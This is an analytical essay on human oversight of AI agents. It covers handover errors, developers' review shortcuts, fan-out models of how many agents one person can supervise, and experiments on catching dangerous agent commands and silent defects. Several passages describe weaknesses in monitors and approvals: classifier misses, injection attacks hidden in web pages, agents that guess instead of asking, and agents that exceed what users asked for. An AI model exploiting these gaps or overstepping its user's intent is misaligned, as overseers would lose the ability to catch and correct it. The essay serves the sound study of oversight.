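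The station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from the first, and a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the second. Each console had a lever whose function depended on who was using it. For a pilot, the forward position kept fuel flowing to the engine and the middle position cut it off. For a camera operator, the middle position locked the camera's iris, and the lever usually stayed there.

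The pilot took over from a colleague at 3:00 a.m. after a normal briefing. Soon afterwards, a screen on the first console went blank and came back with frozen data. He decided to move control to the second console. Under the checklist, he was supposed to match the second console's levers to those on the first before switching, and to have a pilot in each seat. He was in a hurry and didn't use the checklist, so the lever on the second console stayed in the middle.

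| Time | What happened | What the crew knew or believed |
|---|---|---|
| After 3:00 | The first console froze | They correctly recognised a lock-up |
| 3:32:57 | Control moved to the second console, which cut off the fuel | The pilot had checked the ignition and stabiliser settings, but not the lever |
| 3:33:01 | A display showed an engine-out warning | A technician heard an alarm and thought the satellite link had failed |
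| Soon after | The aircraft began to lose height | The pilot didn't know why. The technician recalled him saying that the second console had locked up too |
| Next | The technician switched off the station's transmitter | They expected the aircraft to climb and follow its programmed lost-link route |

Without an engine, the aircraft could not climb. It had also shut down its satellite link to save battery power, so nobody could reach it once it glided below the ground antenna's line of sight. It crashed at about 3:50, within 100 yards of a house, and injured no one.

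The second console had never locked up, and in its *Safety Recommendation* (2007), the NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the problem quickly. In July 2004, a Coast Guard crew switched positions on a similar aircraft, cut off its fuel, and then restarted the engine. At Nogales, the station stopped receiving data about two minutes after the engine warning.

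The signs of engine failure could also easily be mistaken for another frozen console. The display was blank, and the aircraft would not hold its height. The pilot had just seen a console freeze, and the station's log listed 16 lock-ups since December. The second console's main display did not show engine data, because camera operators don't need it. The engine warning appeared on a lower display among several others, in no order of importance, and its alarm sounded like every other alarm.

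Switching off the transmitter made sense if the console had frozen and the engine was running, but the engine had stopped, so this cut the link the pilot could have used to restart the engine. An instructor arrived shortly afterwards, looked at the controls and said they were in the wrong positions. He was more experienced, and he had not spent the previous few minutes thinking about a frozen console.

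The mistaken belief was only part of the cause. Customs and Border Protection had allowed the pilot to fly only if an instructor was in the station, but the instructor was in a hangar across the ramp when the pilot phoned him. The pilot had 27 hours on the Predator B and 519 on the earlier Predator A, whose console has no such lever to match. The NTSB gave the skipped checklist and the instructor's absence as the probable cause, and listed the unresolved lock-ups, poor maintenance procedures and weak supervision of the programme as contributing factors.

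### What a handover leaves behind

Before the crash, one pilot handed over to another, and control of the aircraft moved from one console to another. The pilots briefed each other, but the lever setting that kept the engine running did not carry over to the new console.

Pilots in the study by Hobbs and Null reported similar mismatches. In one, an aircraft was on the ground with its engine idling and its parking brake on. Another station then took control with its own brake setting off and its power setting at 80%, so the engine revved up and the aircraft jumped its chocks. Another pilot pointed an antenna at an aircraft just to receive its picture, but accidentally took control of it because the station's transmitters were on.

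Someone who takes over a colleague's AI agent could make the same kind of mistake. If the colleague had switched on automatic approval, the agent could make a change when the newcomer only wanted a proposal. The newcomer would need to know what permissions the agent has, which system it is connected to, and how far the work has got.

A handover can also expose an error, because the person arriving has to ask about things the person leaving takes for granted. That may be how the new crew found the outdated lost-link procedure.

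### How developers follow their agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. The developers rarely watched their agents in real time, and most never made a point of reading the agents' reasoning. They usually broke work into small tasks that an agent could finish quickly, so a glance during the run or a check at the end seemed enough.

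When developers spotted trouble during a run, they often relied on indirect cues, such as an unusually long running time or a conversation with too many turns. One developer had learned that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent would start doing "random things" nobody had asked for. Like the sound of the engine to a pilot on board, these cues suggest that something is wrong without showing what, and using them requires knowing what is normal. Seven hours may be normal for an overnight run, so a long running time is no longer a useful cue.

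Noticing the drift did not always help. One developer found that an agent rarely got back on track after a correction, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

The developers spent more effort on reviewing finished work, where Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts:

- *Trusting the plan.* Developers treated a good plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had then done. One looked only at the plan and the outcome, and did not care what happened in between.
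- *Trusting the tests.* Developers took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One thought that nobody would need to read the code at all if people could guarantee the quality of the tests.
- *Skimming.* Developers looked over summaries, stated reasons and lists of changes for anything odd. One asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data moved through its code.
- *Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground.* One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought it looked right, but admitted to being no judge of Go. Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed.

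Each shortcut replaces the question of what the agent did with an easier one. This works when both questions have the same answer, as they often do. But the answers differed for Magentic-UI's guessed ticket price and for the insecure code that passed its tests. Two agents can also agree because they made the same mistake.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as a necessary adaptation to having more material than anyone can read, not as laziness. The developers were also more careful when the stakes were higher. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Another read and approved every line of serious software, because colleagues would make decisions that depended on the developer knowing exactly how it worked.

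The interviews cannot show how many errors the developers missed because of the shortcuts, since nobody checked their work. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 used agents regularly. Their tasks were small, which probably made oversight easier than it is on the much longer runs that have since become common.

### Coming back after an hour

Suppose an overseer returns after an hour to the agent that was preparing data for an analysis, and it asks to replace the original file with a cleaned version. To answer, the overseer has to remember what the analysis is for, find out that the agent dropped the incomplete records, and work out whose records those were. They also need to know whether another copy of the original exists and whether later steps already depend on the smaller file. Before leaving, they may have had a doubt about one of the columns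 and meant to look into it, but they never wrote it down, so they won't find it in the log.

Bainbridge's account of plant operators explains why it takes time to rebuild a picture of what a system is doing. The picture operators carry in their heads consists mostly of conclusions they have already drawn, such as what the plant will do next and how they intend to respond, and contains few raw readings. An operator who has to act before rebuilding it has very little information to go on. At plants under manual control, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

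That figure describes a habit at work, not a timed experiment, and it may not carry over to AI agents. An agent can wait while the overseer reads, whereas a chemical process keeps going. But the plant operators already knew their equipment well, and an agent may have built something its overseer has never seen. One of the developers wanted to make a very small change, something like a font size, to code an agent had written, and spent "quite a bit of time" working out how the code fitted together. Another compared reviewing an agent's code to reading somebody else's handwriting.

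Reading an agent's output can take up much of an overseer's time, and some of the reading has to be repeated after each correction. At 240 words a minute, the output from one average instruction to Claude Code takes ten minutes to read. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to review all the code again after asking for a fix, because the agent might have changed other things.

An overseer who comes back after an hour and approves a new file in 15 seconds has probably not rebuilt their understanding of what the system is doing. If rebuilding it takes 15 minutes and the overseer checks in once an hour, they spend a quarter of their time catching up with one agent, which limits how many agents they can oversee. The National Academies call for new ways to help people regain awareness quickly, and note that making a system more transparent helps only once somebody is paying attention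 to it.

### Does overseeing agents erode the skills it needs?

Mitchell and colleagues go further than the out-of-the-loop problem, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents erodes the abilities needed to supervise them well. This combines a loss of awareness with a loss of skill. An overseer who has lost awareness of a task may recover it by spending half an hour with the log, but one who has lost the skill to judge the work could read the whole log and still miss the error.

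The evidence that overseers lose awareness during a task is fairly strong. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the out-of-the-loop experiments, the developers' shortcuts, and reports of approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. The experiments studied other kinds of automation, and the reports about agents are mostly people's own accounts, but they are consistent with each other.

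The evidence that overseers lose skill over months is thinner and less direct, but Bainbridge gives a plausible mechanism. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and physical skills fade without practice. An experienced operator adjusts a process smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overcorrects and makes it swing around its target, much as people do when steering a robot arm through a delay. After a long period of monitoring, an expert may perform like a beginner. Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

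Mitchell and colleagues raise the same worry about people who learn a job with an agent from the start. They cite a study of doctors at several centres that reported a risk of lost skill after the doctors had used AI during colonoscopies. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres could have contributed, and the doctors were examining patients themselves, not supervising an agent. They also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. This suggests that people thought less hard while using the model, but it doesn't show that they were worse at writing or judging essays without it afterwards.

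A direct test would measure how well people catch agents' errors, have some of them delegate their work for several months while others keep doing it by hand, and then measure both groups again. Mitchell and colleagues present no evidence from such a test. Experience might also improve some parts of oversight, which would fit the finding that long-time users of Claude Code interrupt it more often.

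Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines and autocomplete. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while keeping track of a multi-step plan. They also doubt that people can adapt quickly enough, because agents keep changing. Their argument is a good reason not to count on adaptation, but it doesn't show that skills are declining.

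Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could reinforce itself. Developers often use people's approvals and ratings to train and evaluate models. A tired overseer may approve a confident summary without checking it. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training can favour summaries that are easy to approve over ones that help people find mistakes, and the next overseer will have even less reason to look closely. They present this as a risk and have not measured it in a deployed system.

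## How many agents can one person oversee?

An overseer who checks on an agent once an hour has most of that hour free and can use it to start another agent. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people in their research organisation at Microsoft who regularly run several agents at once. These developers usually opened a second session, and then perhaps a third, because they were idle while the first agent worked. Eight of the 14 typically ran three at once, and on average the group did 45% of its coding with several agents in parallel. One developer who ran five or six was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or redirecting it.

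The developers often missed when an agent needed attention, especially when it asked a question or hit an error, and would come back to a session to find the agent stuck. One developer had forgotten what they told the agent in the first window by the time they returned to it.

### The fan-out model

Roboticists met the same problem when one person began to operate several robots. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) gives the name "fan-out" to the number of machines that one person can supervise effectively, and estimates it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working well again, including the time spent thinking. The formula is:

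fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each agent runs unattended for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention. While one agent runs, the overseer can attend to four others for 3 minutes each, so one person can oversee five agents (12/3 + 1).

If the overseer also needs 2 minutes at the start of each visit to remember what that agent is doing, each visit takes 5 minutes and fan-out falls to 12/5 + 1 = 3.4, or about three agents. The overseer could handle five again only if each agent ran unattended for 20 minutes. If catching up took the 15 minutes that some plant operators allowed themselves before a shift, the overseer could manage only one agent.

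Olsen and Goodrich thought this context switching would probably limit fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots became. They also expected each switch to take longer as the number of robots grew, because the operator would have more to keep in mind. A calculation that uses the same interaction time for one agent and for five is therefore too optimistic.

Longer neglect times don't always raise fan-out either. If a more detailed brief lets an agent run for 24 minutes instead of 12, but takes 6 minutes of the overseer's time instead of 3, fan-out is still five.

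### Time spent waiting for the overseer

The formula assumes that a person attends to each machine as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that unmanned aircraft spend waiting for their operator. They distinguished three kinds of wait:

- *Interaction*: the operator is working on the aircraft's problem but has not solved it yet.
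- *Queueing*: the operator is busy with another aircraft.
- *Loss of situation awareness*: the operator has not realised that the aircraft needs attention.

Interaction time already includes the interaction wait. The other two lengthen the time before the machine is working properly again:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + queueing wait + awareness wait) + 1

If each agent in the example waited another 5 minutes because the overseer was busy or had not noticed it, fan-out would fall to 12/(5 + 5) + 1 = 2.2 agents.

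Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in a simulation. Twelve people, nine with piloting experience, each supervised four military aircraft at once. The aircraft followed planned routes to their targets, and the participants had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven changes and one with 13. The participants had different amounts of help. Three worked from a table of text, three had a timeline, and three had a timeline with suggestions for avoiding busy periods. For the last three, the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself unless they vetoed it within 30 seconds.

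Waits caused by lost awareness averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for interaction and 35 for queueing. Cummings and Mitchell counted a wait as lost awareness only when the participant was doing nothing else, so a heavy workload at that moment does not explain it. Some participants forgot a target and left an aircraft circling, and others let one fly into a threat area. Including the waits cut the predicted number of aircraft per person by 36% even when the computer did the arming and firing, and by up to 67% with other types of help. Participants who received suggestions spent so long trying to perfect the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft.

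There were only three people for each type of help, so the differences between the types are tentative. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, so the number of seconds won't carry over to AI agents. But the finding that operators lost more time to not noticing than to being busy fits the developers' accounts of finding their agents stuck.

A better display can shorten that wait. Long and colleagues gave 16 developers a tool that helped them divide up their work, showed each agent's status and flashed when an agent had a question. On short coding tasks, the tool increased the number of work items they completed per minute by 63% and raised the average maximum number of agents they ran at once from 2.3 to 3.3. But the developers did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The experiment measured how many agents people could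 keep working, but not how many they could check, because the tasks did not require them to review any code.

### When every machine asks at once

Waymo's robotaxis show how many machines one person can oversee when the machines seldom need help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the number of remote assistants on duty worldwide at about 70 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or around 43 cars per assistant. The assistants respond to requests from the cars rather than monitoring them continuously, and a car can reject their advice.

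If the whole fleet were on the road, 70 people could give each car at most 1.4 minutes of help per hour on average. How much help the cars need is unknown. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's inquiry disclosed how often their assistants intervene.

Requests for help can also surge far above the average. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day and sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo later told a city hearing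 that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders, according to the local transportation authority, SFCTA.

If an online service failed, the coding agents that rely on it could all get stuck at once and cause a similar surge. Waymo's remedy was to give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This shortens the queue by leaving more decisions to the cars.

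### Agents that never ask

All of these calculations assume that someone can see when a machine needs attention, so they don't account for agents that go wrong without asking for help.

The formula gives a long neglect time to an agent that guesses instead of asking. Suppose an agent works for 12 minutes and then cannot find a price. If it stops to ask, and the answer takes 3 minutes, fan-out is five. If it guesses the price and works for another hour before it needs 3 minutes of attention, its neglect time is 72 minutes and fan-out appears to be 25, but the work now contains an error that the overseer doesn't know about. An estimate based on requests for help can therefore rise because agents have become more capable or because they have stopped asking.

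Olsen and Goodrich described a similar problem with robots. A robot can move quickly towards its target and still be heading into a dead end, so a measure based on its speed will look good until the robot has to turn back. In their experiments, users often spotted the dead end and stepped in before the robot detected anything wrong. To do the same for an AI agent, an overseer has to spend time on work that nothing has flagged.

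Software that chooses where the overseer should look can make them less likely to notice a problem. Olsen and Goodrich gave the example of a security system that displays the cameras with the most movement, so in a windstorm the guard sees trees waving in the car park. Similarly, a dashboard that ranks agents by errors and pauses would put a smoothly running agent at the bottom of the list, even if it was dropping the wrong records.

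Looking at the work may not be enough to catch defects either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing an AI agent. Those who missed silent defects had often run tests and inspected the output, but they had not produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the fault. Participants were about equally confident on every task, although they detected far more defects on some tasks than on others.

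Making agents ask more often can itself weaken oversight. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. The second nominally provides more oversight, but its routine requests use up attention that the reviewer needs for a dangerous one. This result comes from a model of a reviewer who tires, not from an experiment with people, though it is consistent with evidence that detection falls over a long session.

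### What happened when output doubled

If people can properly check only a limited amount of work, more faults should get through when each person produces much more of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this among 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The share that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, fell slightly.

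The company did not assign AI tools at random, and He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI accounted for an increase of about 1.5 times, not the full doubling. They counted changes, not how many agents each developer ran, so the study tests the effects of higher output rather than the effects of running more agents.

A revert shows that somebody noticed a fault, traced it to a particular change and undid that change. It does not reveal faults that nobody has found, faults that someone repaired with a new change, or code that works but will be hard to maintain. Suppose four of every 100 changes are faulty, and people notice and revert two of them. If eight are faulty and people still notice and revert only two, the revert rate stays at 2% while the number of missed faults rises from two to six.

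A steady revert rate is therefore good evidence against a sudden wave of obvious failures, but weak evidence that people are catching as many faults as before. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to fix AI-written changes soon after merging them. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests that they were simply busier. Bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests overall, but the data cannot show whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

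The effect on review was much clearer. The number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before the increase | After the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

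The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those changes may have needed no comment, but the pattern suggests that reviewers had little capacity left for closer reading.

Closer review also remained slow. Among pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, up from about 63 hours before the increase. Human reviewers did not get any faster, and the company kept pace by letting more work bypass them.

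Other organisations show some of the same changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with it. He et al. found no such gap between AI and non-AI changes by the same author in the same month, so part of the difference may come from who uses AI and when.

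By June 2026, reviewers in the 224 organisations were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had written on code in early 2024. For code with no detectable AI use, the figure was 46%. Some of that code may contain undetected AI work, but reviewers with more to read may also be giving less attention to everything, including code their colleagues write by hand.

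## How often do people catch a harmful or faulty action?

Reviewers who write fewer comments don't necessarily miss more faults. To measure how often people miss faults, researchers have to plant one and see who finds it. Several experiments in 2026 did this with people overseeing AI agents.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic published the largest of these experiments in August 2026, when it made automated approval the default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

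The testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. The classifier that approves or blocks actions in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

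The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%. If the testers and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16. The commands that got past the classifier therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch as well.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session rejected it about 17% of the time. Those who saw it after 50 or more earlier prompts rejected it about 5% of the time, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to swap in the command, and testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

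The testers might have been more careful if their own database had been at risk. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. Anthropic was also assessing its own product and published the result to justify a change to it.

Another limit of the experiment is that every command in the comparison was dangerous, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports both wrongly blocked actions and misses. An earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work, and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean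 up the PR" does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history.

Outside companies also tested auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote synthetic attacks to find the classifier's weak points. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack three Claude models with instructions hidden in web pages and other material. None of its 720 attempts succeeded with auto mode on. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09% even with permission checks switched off, so this test is little evidence of what the classifier adds.

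### What people approve in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, a much higher rate than for commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That probably explains part of the difference, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with. A user may reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way, but has no similar reason to reject a request to run the tests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, adds that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

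Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. About 43% had a rule that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything.

Approval prompts do not always show what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of those cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some cases involving both.

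Knowing about the risks does not seem to make people more careful. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who knew of none, the figure was 43%. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. The answers are self-reported and may not match what developers actually do.

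Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows in a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

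These rates cover only flagged sessions, and most sessions are never flagged. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. If an attempt that the classifier blocks can still cause a flag, the auto mode group would include more sessions in which nothing bad happened, which would lower its percentage. The comparison is consistent with the experiment with the testers but is weaker evidence.

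### Faulty work that passes its checks

A permission prompt comes before the action, whereas *Looks Fine to Me* tested what people catch just after an agent has finished, while they still have the work in front of them. Its 36 participants each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, one function was correct, one had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and one had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality.

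One function had to add up each gym member's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code would not necessarily expose the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it at once, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%). After seeing the results for their first three functions, they fixed 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). They were no more likely to run extra checks in the second round, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. Success also depended heavily on the task. Nine of 12 participants found the refund error, but only one noticed that another function merged back-to-back classes into one.

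The researchers followed all 71 attempts to see where people went wrong:

| Stage reached | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Did more than the required check | 65 |
| Tested a risk connected with the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop was between the first two rows, where people were checking but not for anything in particular. In five attempts, the evidence was on the screen but the participant did not realise what it meant.

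Participants rated their confidence on 43 of the missed defects, and 34 of those ratings (79%) were 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.1 for defects they caught and 3.5 for those they missed. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairing the defect, so the difference does not show how many more defects a longer review would catch.

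Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced Python programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure seems to have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defect came in the next task, but only one of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds more widely, it is a problem for oversight of reliable agents, because an overseer will usually see many successes between failures.

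Security problems can be even harder to catch, because a task description may not mention them. In the 14 coding sessions in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only two participants caught a security problem that the task had not mentioned. One noticed that the AI-written code took a user's identity from the submitted request, so anyone could change somebody else's profile. The other found one by asking the AI whether there were further concerns.

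### Why people miss what is in front of them

Psychologists have studied three effects that may contribute to these misses. The oldest is the vigilance decrement, which Bainbridge warned about: people detect less as a long watch goes on. In 1948 Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a clock face in small steps and report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about a tenth within half an hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance could restore it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, as Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement*.

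Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a signal from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they report one. If a reviewer's sensitivity has dropped, they can no longer see that a command is odd, whereas if their criterion has risen, they see that it is odd but let it go. Early experiments found evidence for both explanations, and Klein and Feltmate describe recent challenges to the idea that sensitivity declines. They also stress a third possibility, that people stop looking at the display for a while.

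Watching a running log is closer to Mackworth's experiment, in which the double steps of the clock hand were gone in a moment. A permission prompt stays on the screen until somebody answers it, so approving prompts is more like reading mammograms. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a mammogram remains visible until the expert moves on. People still miss things in mammograms because what they are looking for is rare.

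People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues had people search pictures for a target that was present either half the time or only 1% of the time. People missed 7% of the common targets and 30% of the rare ones, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists and airport screeners, and describes it as difficult to reduce.

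People may miss rare targets partly because their minds wander when there is little to find. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people to look for a letter T among Ls, and after a quarter of the trials asked whether they had been thinking about something else. Mind wandering explained much of the low-prevalence effect, but they concluded that rarity probably has some effect of its own.

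In two other approval experiments, dangerous actions were frequent, and people caught a far larger share of them than Anthropic's testers did. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed over 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players caught roughly two-thirds of them, some by blocking nearly everything. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

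The other experiment, in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), had people without software jobs supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who decided whether to allow each action individually blocked 59.6% of those that went too far.

These experiments also differ from Anthropic's in ways other than rarity. Wauters's players knew they were looking for threats, unlike the testers. Yan's participants may also have been happy with some of the extra actions. Almost nine in ten let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only a fifth let it post publicly that they were travelling. People often disagree about what counts as a danger. *Oversight Has a Capacity* had reviewers label 125 agent actions as risky or not, and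 their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Such disagreement matters less for Anthropic's experiment, because its commands were clearly dangerous.

The third effect, automation bias, appears when people rely on a machine to alert them to problems. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced all but six of the events. They missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while the students without the aid missed 0.18.

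The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. They had been warned that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Even so, students with the aid gave more correct responses overall, 89 out of 100 compared with 84 for students without it.

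Experience only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

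Like Skitka's aid, the checks in *Looks Fine to Me* flagged some defects but not others. One participant said that when the checks and the test cases passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." An agent's report that it found no problems can have the same effect. For Anthropic's testers, rarity and session length are more likely explanations, since they had no indication that the dangerous command was safe. The study did not test any of the three effects separately.

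### Ten dangerous commands among 10,000

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 commands over several weeks, and ten of them are dangerous. The table applies the detection rates above and assumes that each dangerous command has the same chance of being caught, whether or not the others are caught.

| Reviewer | Detection rate | Caught on average | Chance of catching none | Chance of catching all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
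| Person, early in a session | 17% | 1.7 | 16% | Almost 0 |
| Person, all testers | 13.6% | 1.4 | 23% | Almost 0 |
| Person, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.5 | 60% | Almost 0 |
| Classifier, August experiment | 89% | 8.9 | Almost 0 | 31% |
| Classifier, March test on real actions | 83% | 8.3 | Almost 0 | 16% |

At 15 seconds per prompt, the person would spend almost 42 hours answering all 10,000, or about 31 hours for each dangerous command caught. If the person also rejected 3% of prompts, as Claude Code users do, they would turn down 300 commands, of which only one or two would be dangerous. Somebody looking at the rejections might conclude that the person had reviewed the commands carefully, even though more than eight dangerous ones had gone through.

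The classifier would do much better, but would probably still let at least one dangerous command through. At the error rate from March, it would also block about 40 harmless ones. Adding the person as a second check would barely help. In Anthropic's experiment, 110 of the 1,053 commands, or about one in ten, got past both.

The real numbers could be better or worse than the table suggests. Its rate of ten dangerous commands in 10,000 is invented, and much lower than in the experiment, where each tester met one within a single session. If rarer dangers are easier to miss, the person would catch fewer. But a developer guarding a live database might check more carefully than a paid tester and catch more.

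### Live approval is a weak baseline

Overseers can miss a problem even when they are present and in time to act. The testers were at the screen with the command in front of them, and it would not run until they answered, so neither delay nor distance explains why they missed so much. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had the finished code open and could take as long as they liked.

This complicates measuring what asynchronous review loses. Suppose an engineer reads the log the next morning and finds three of the ten dangerous commands. That is more than the 1.4 the live approver caught, so the delay seems to have lost nothing, but it is five fewer than the eight an attentive reviewer would have caught. The apparent loss from the delay therefore depends mostly on how good the live reviewer was. Neither comparison accounts for whether the engineer can still undo what the three commands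 did.

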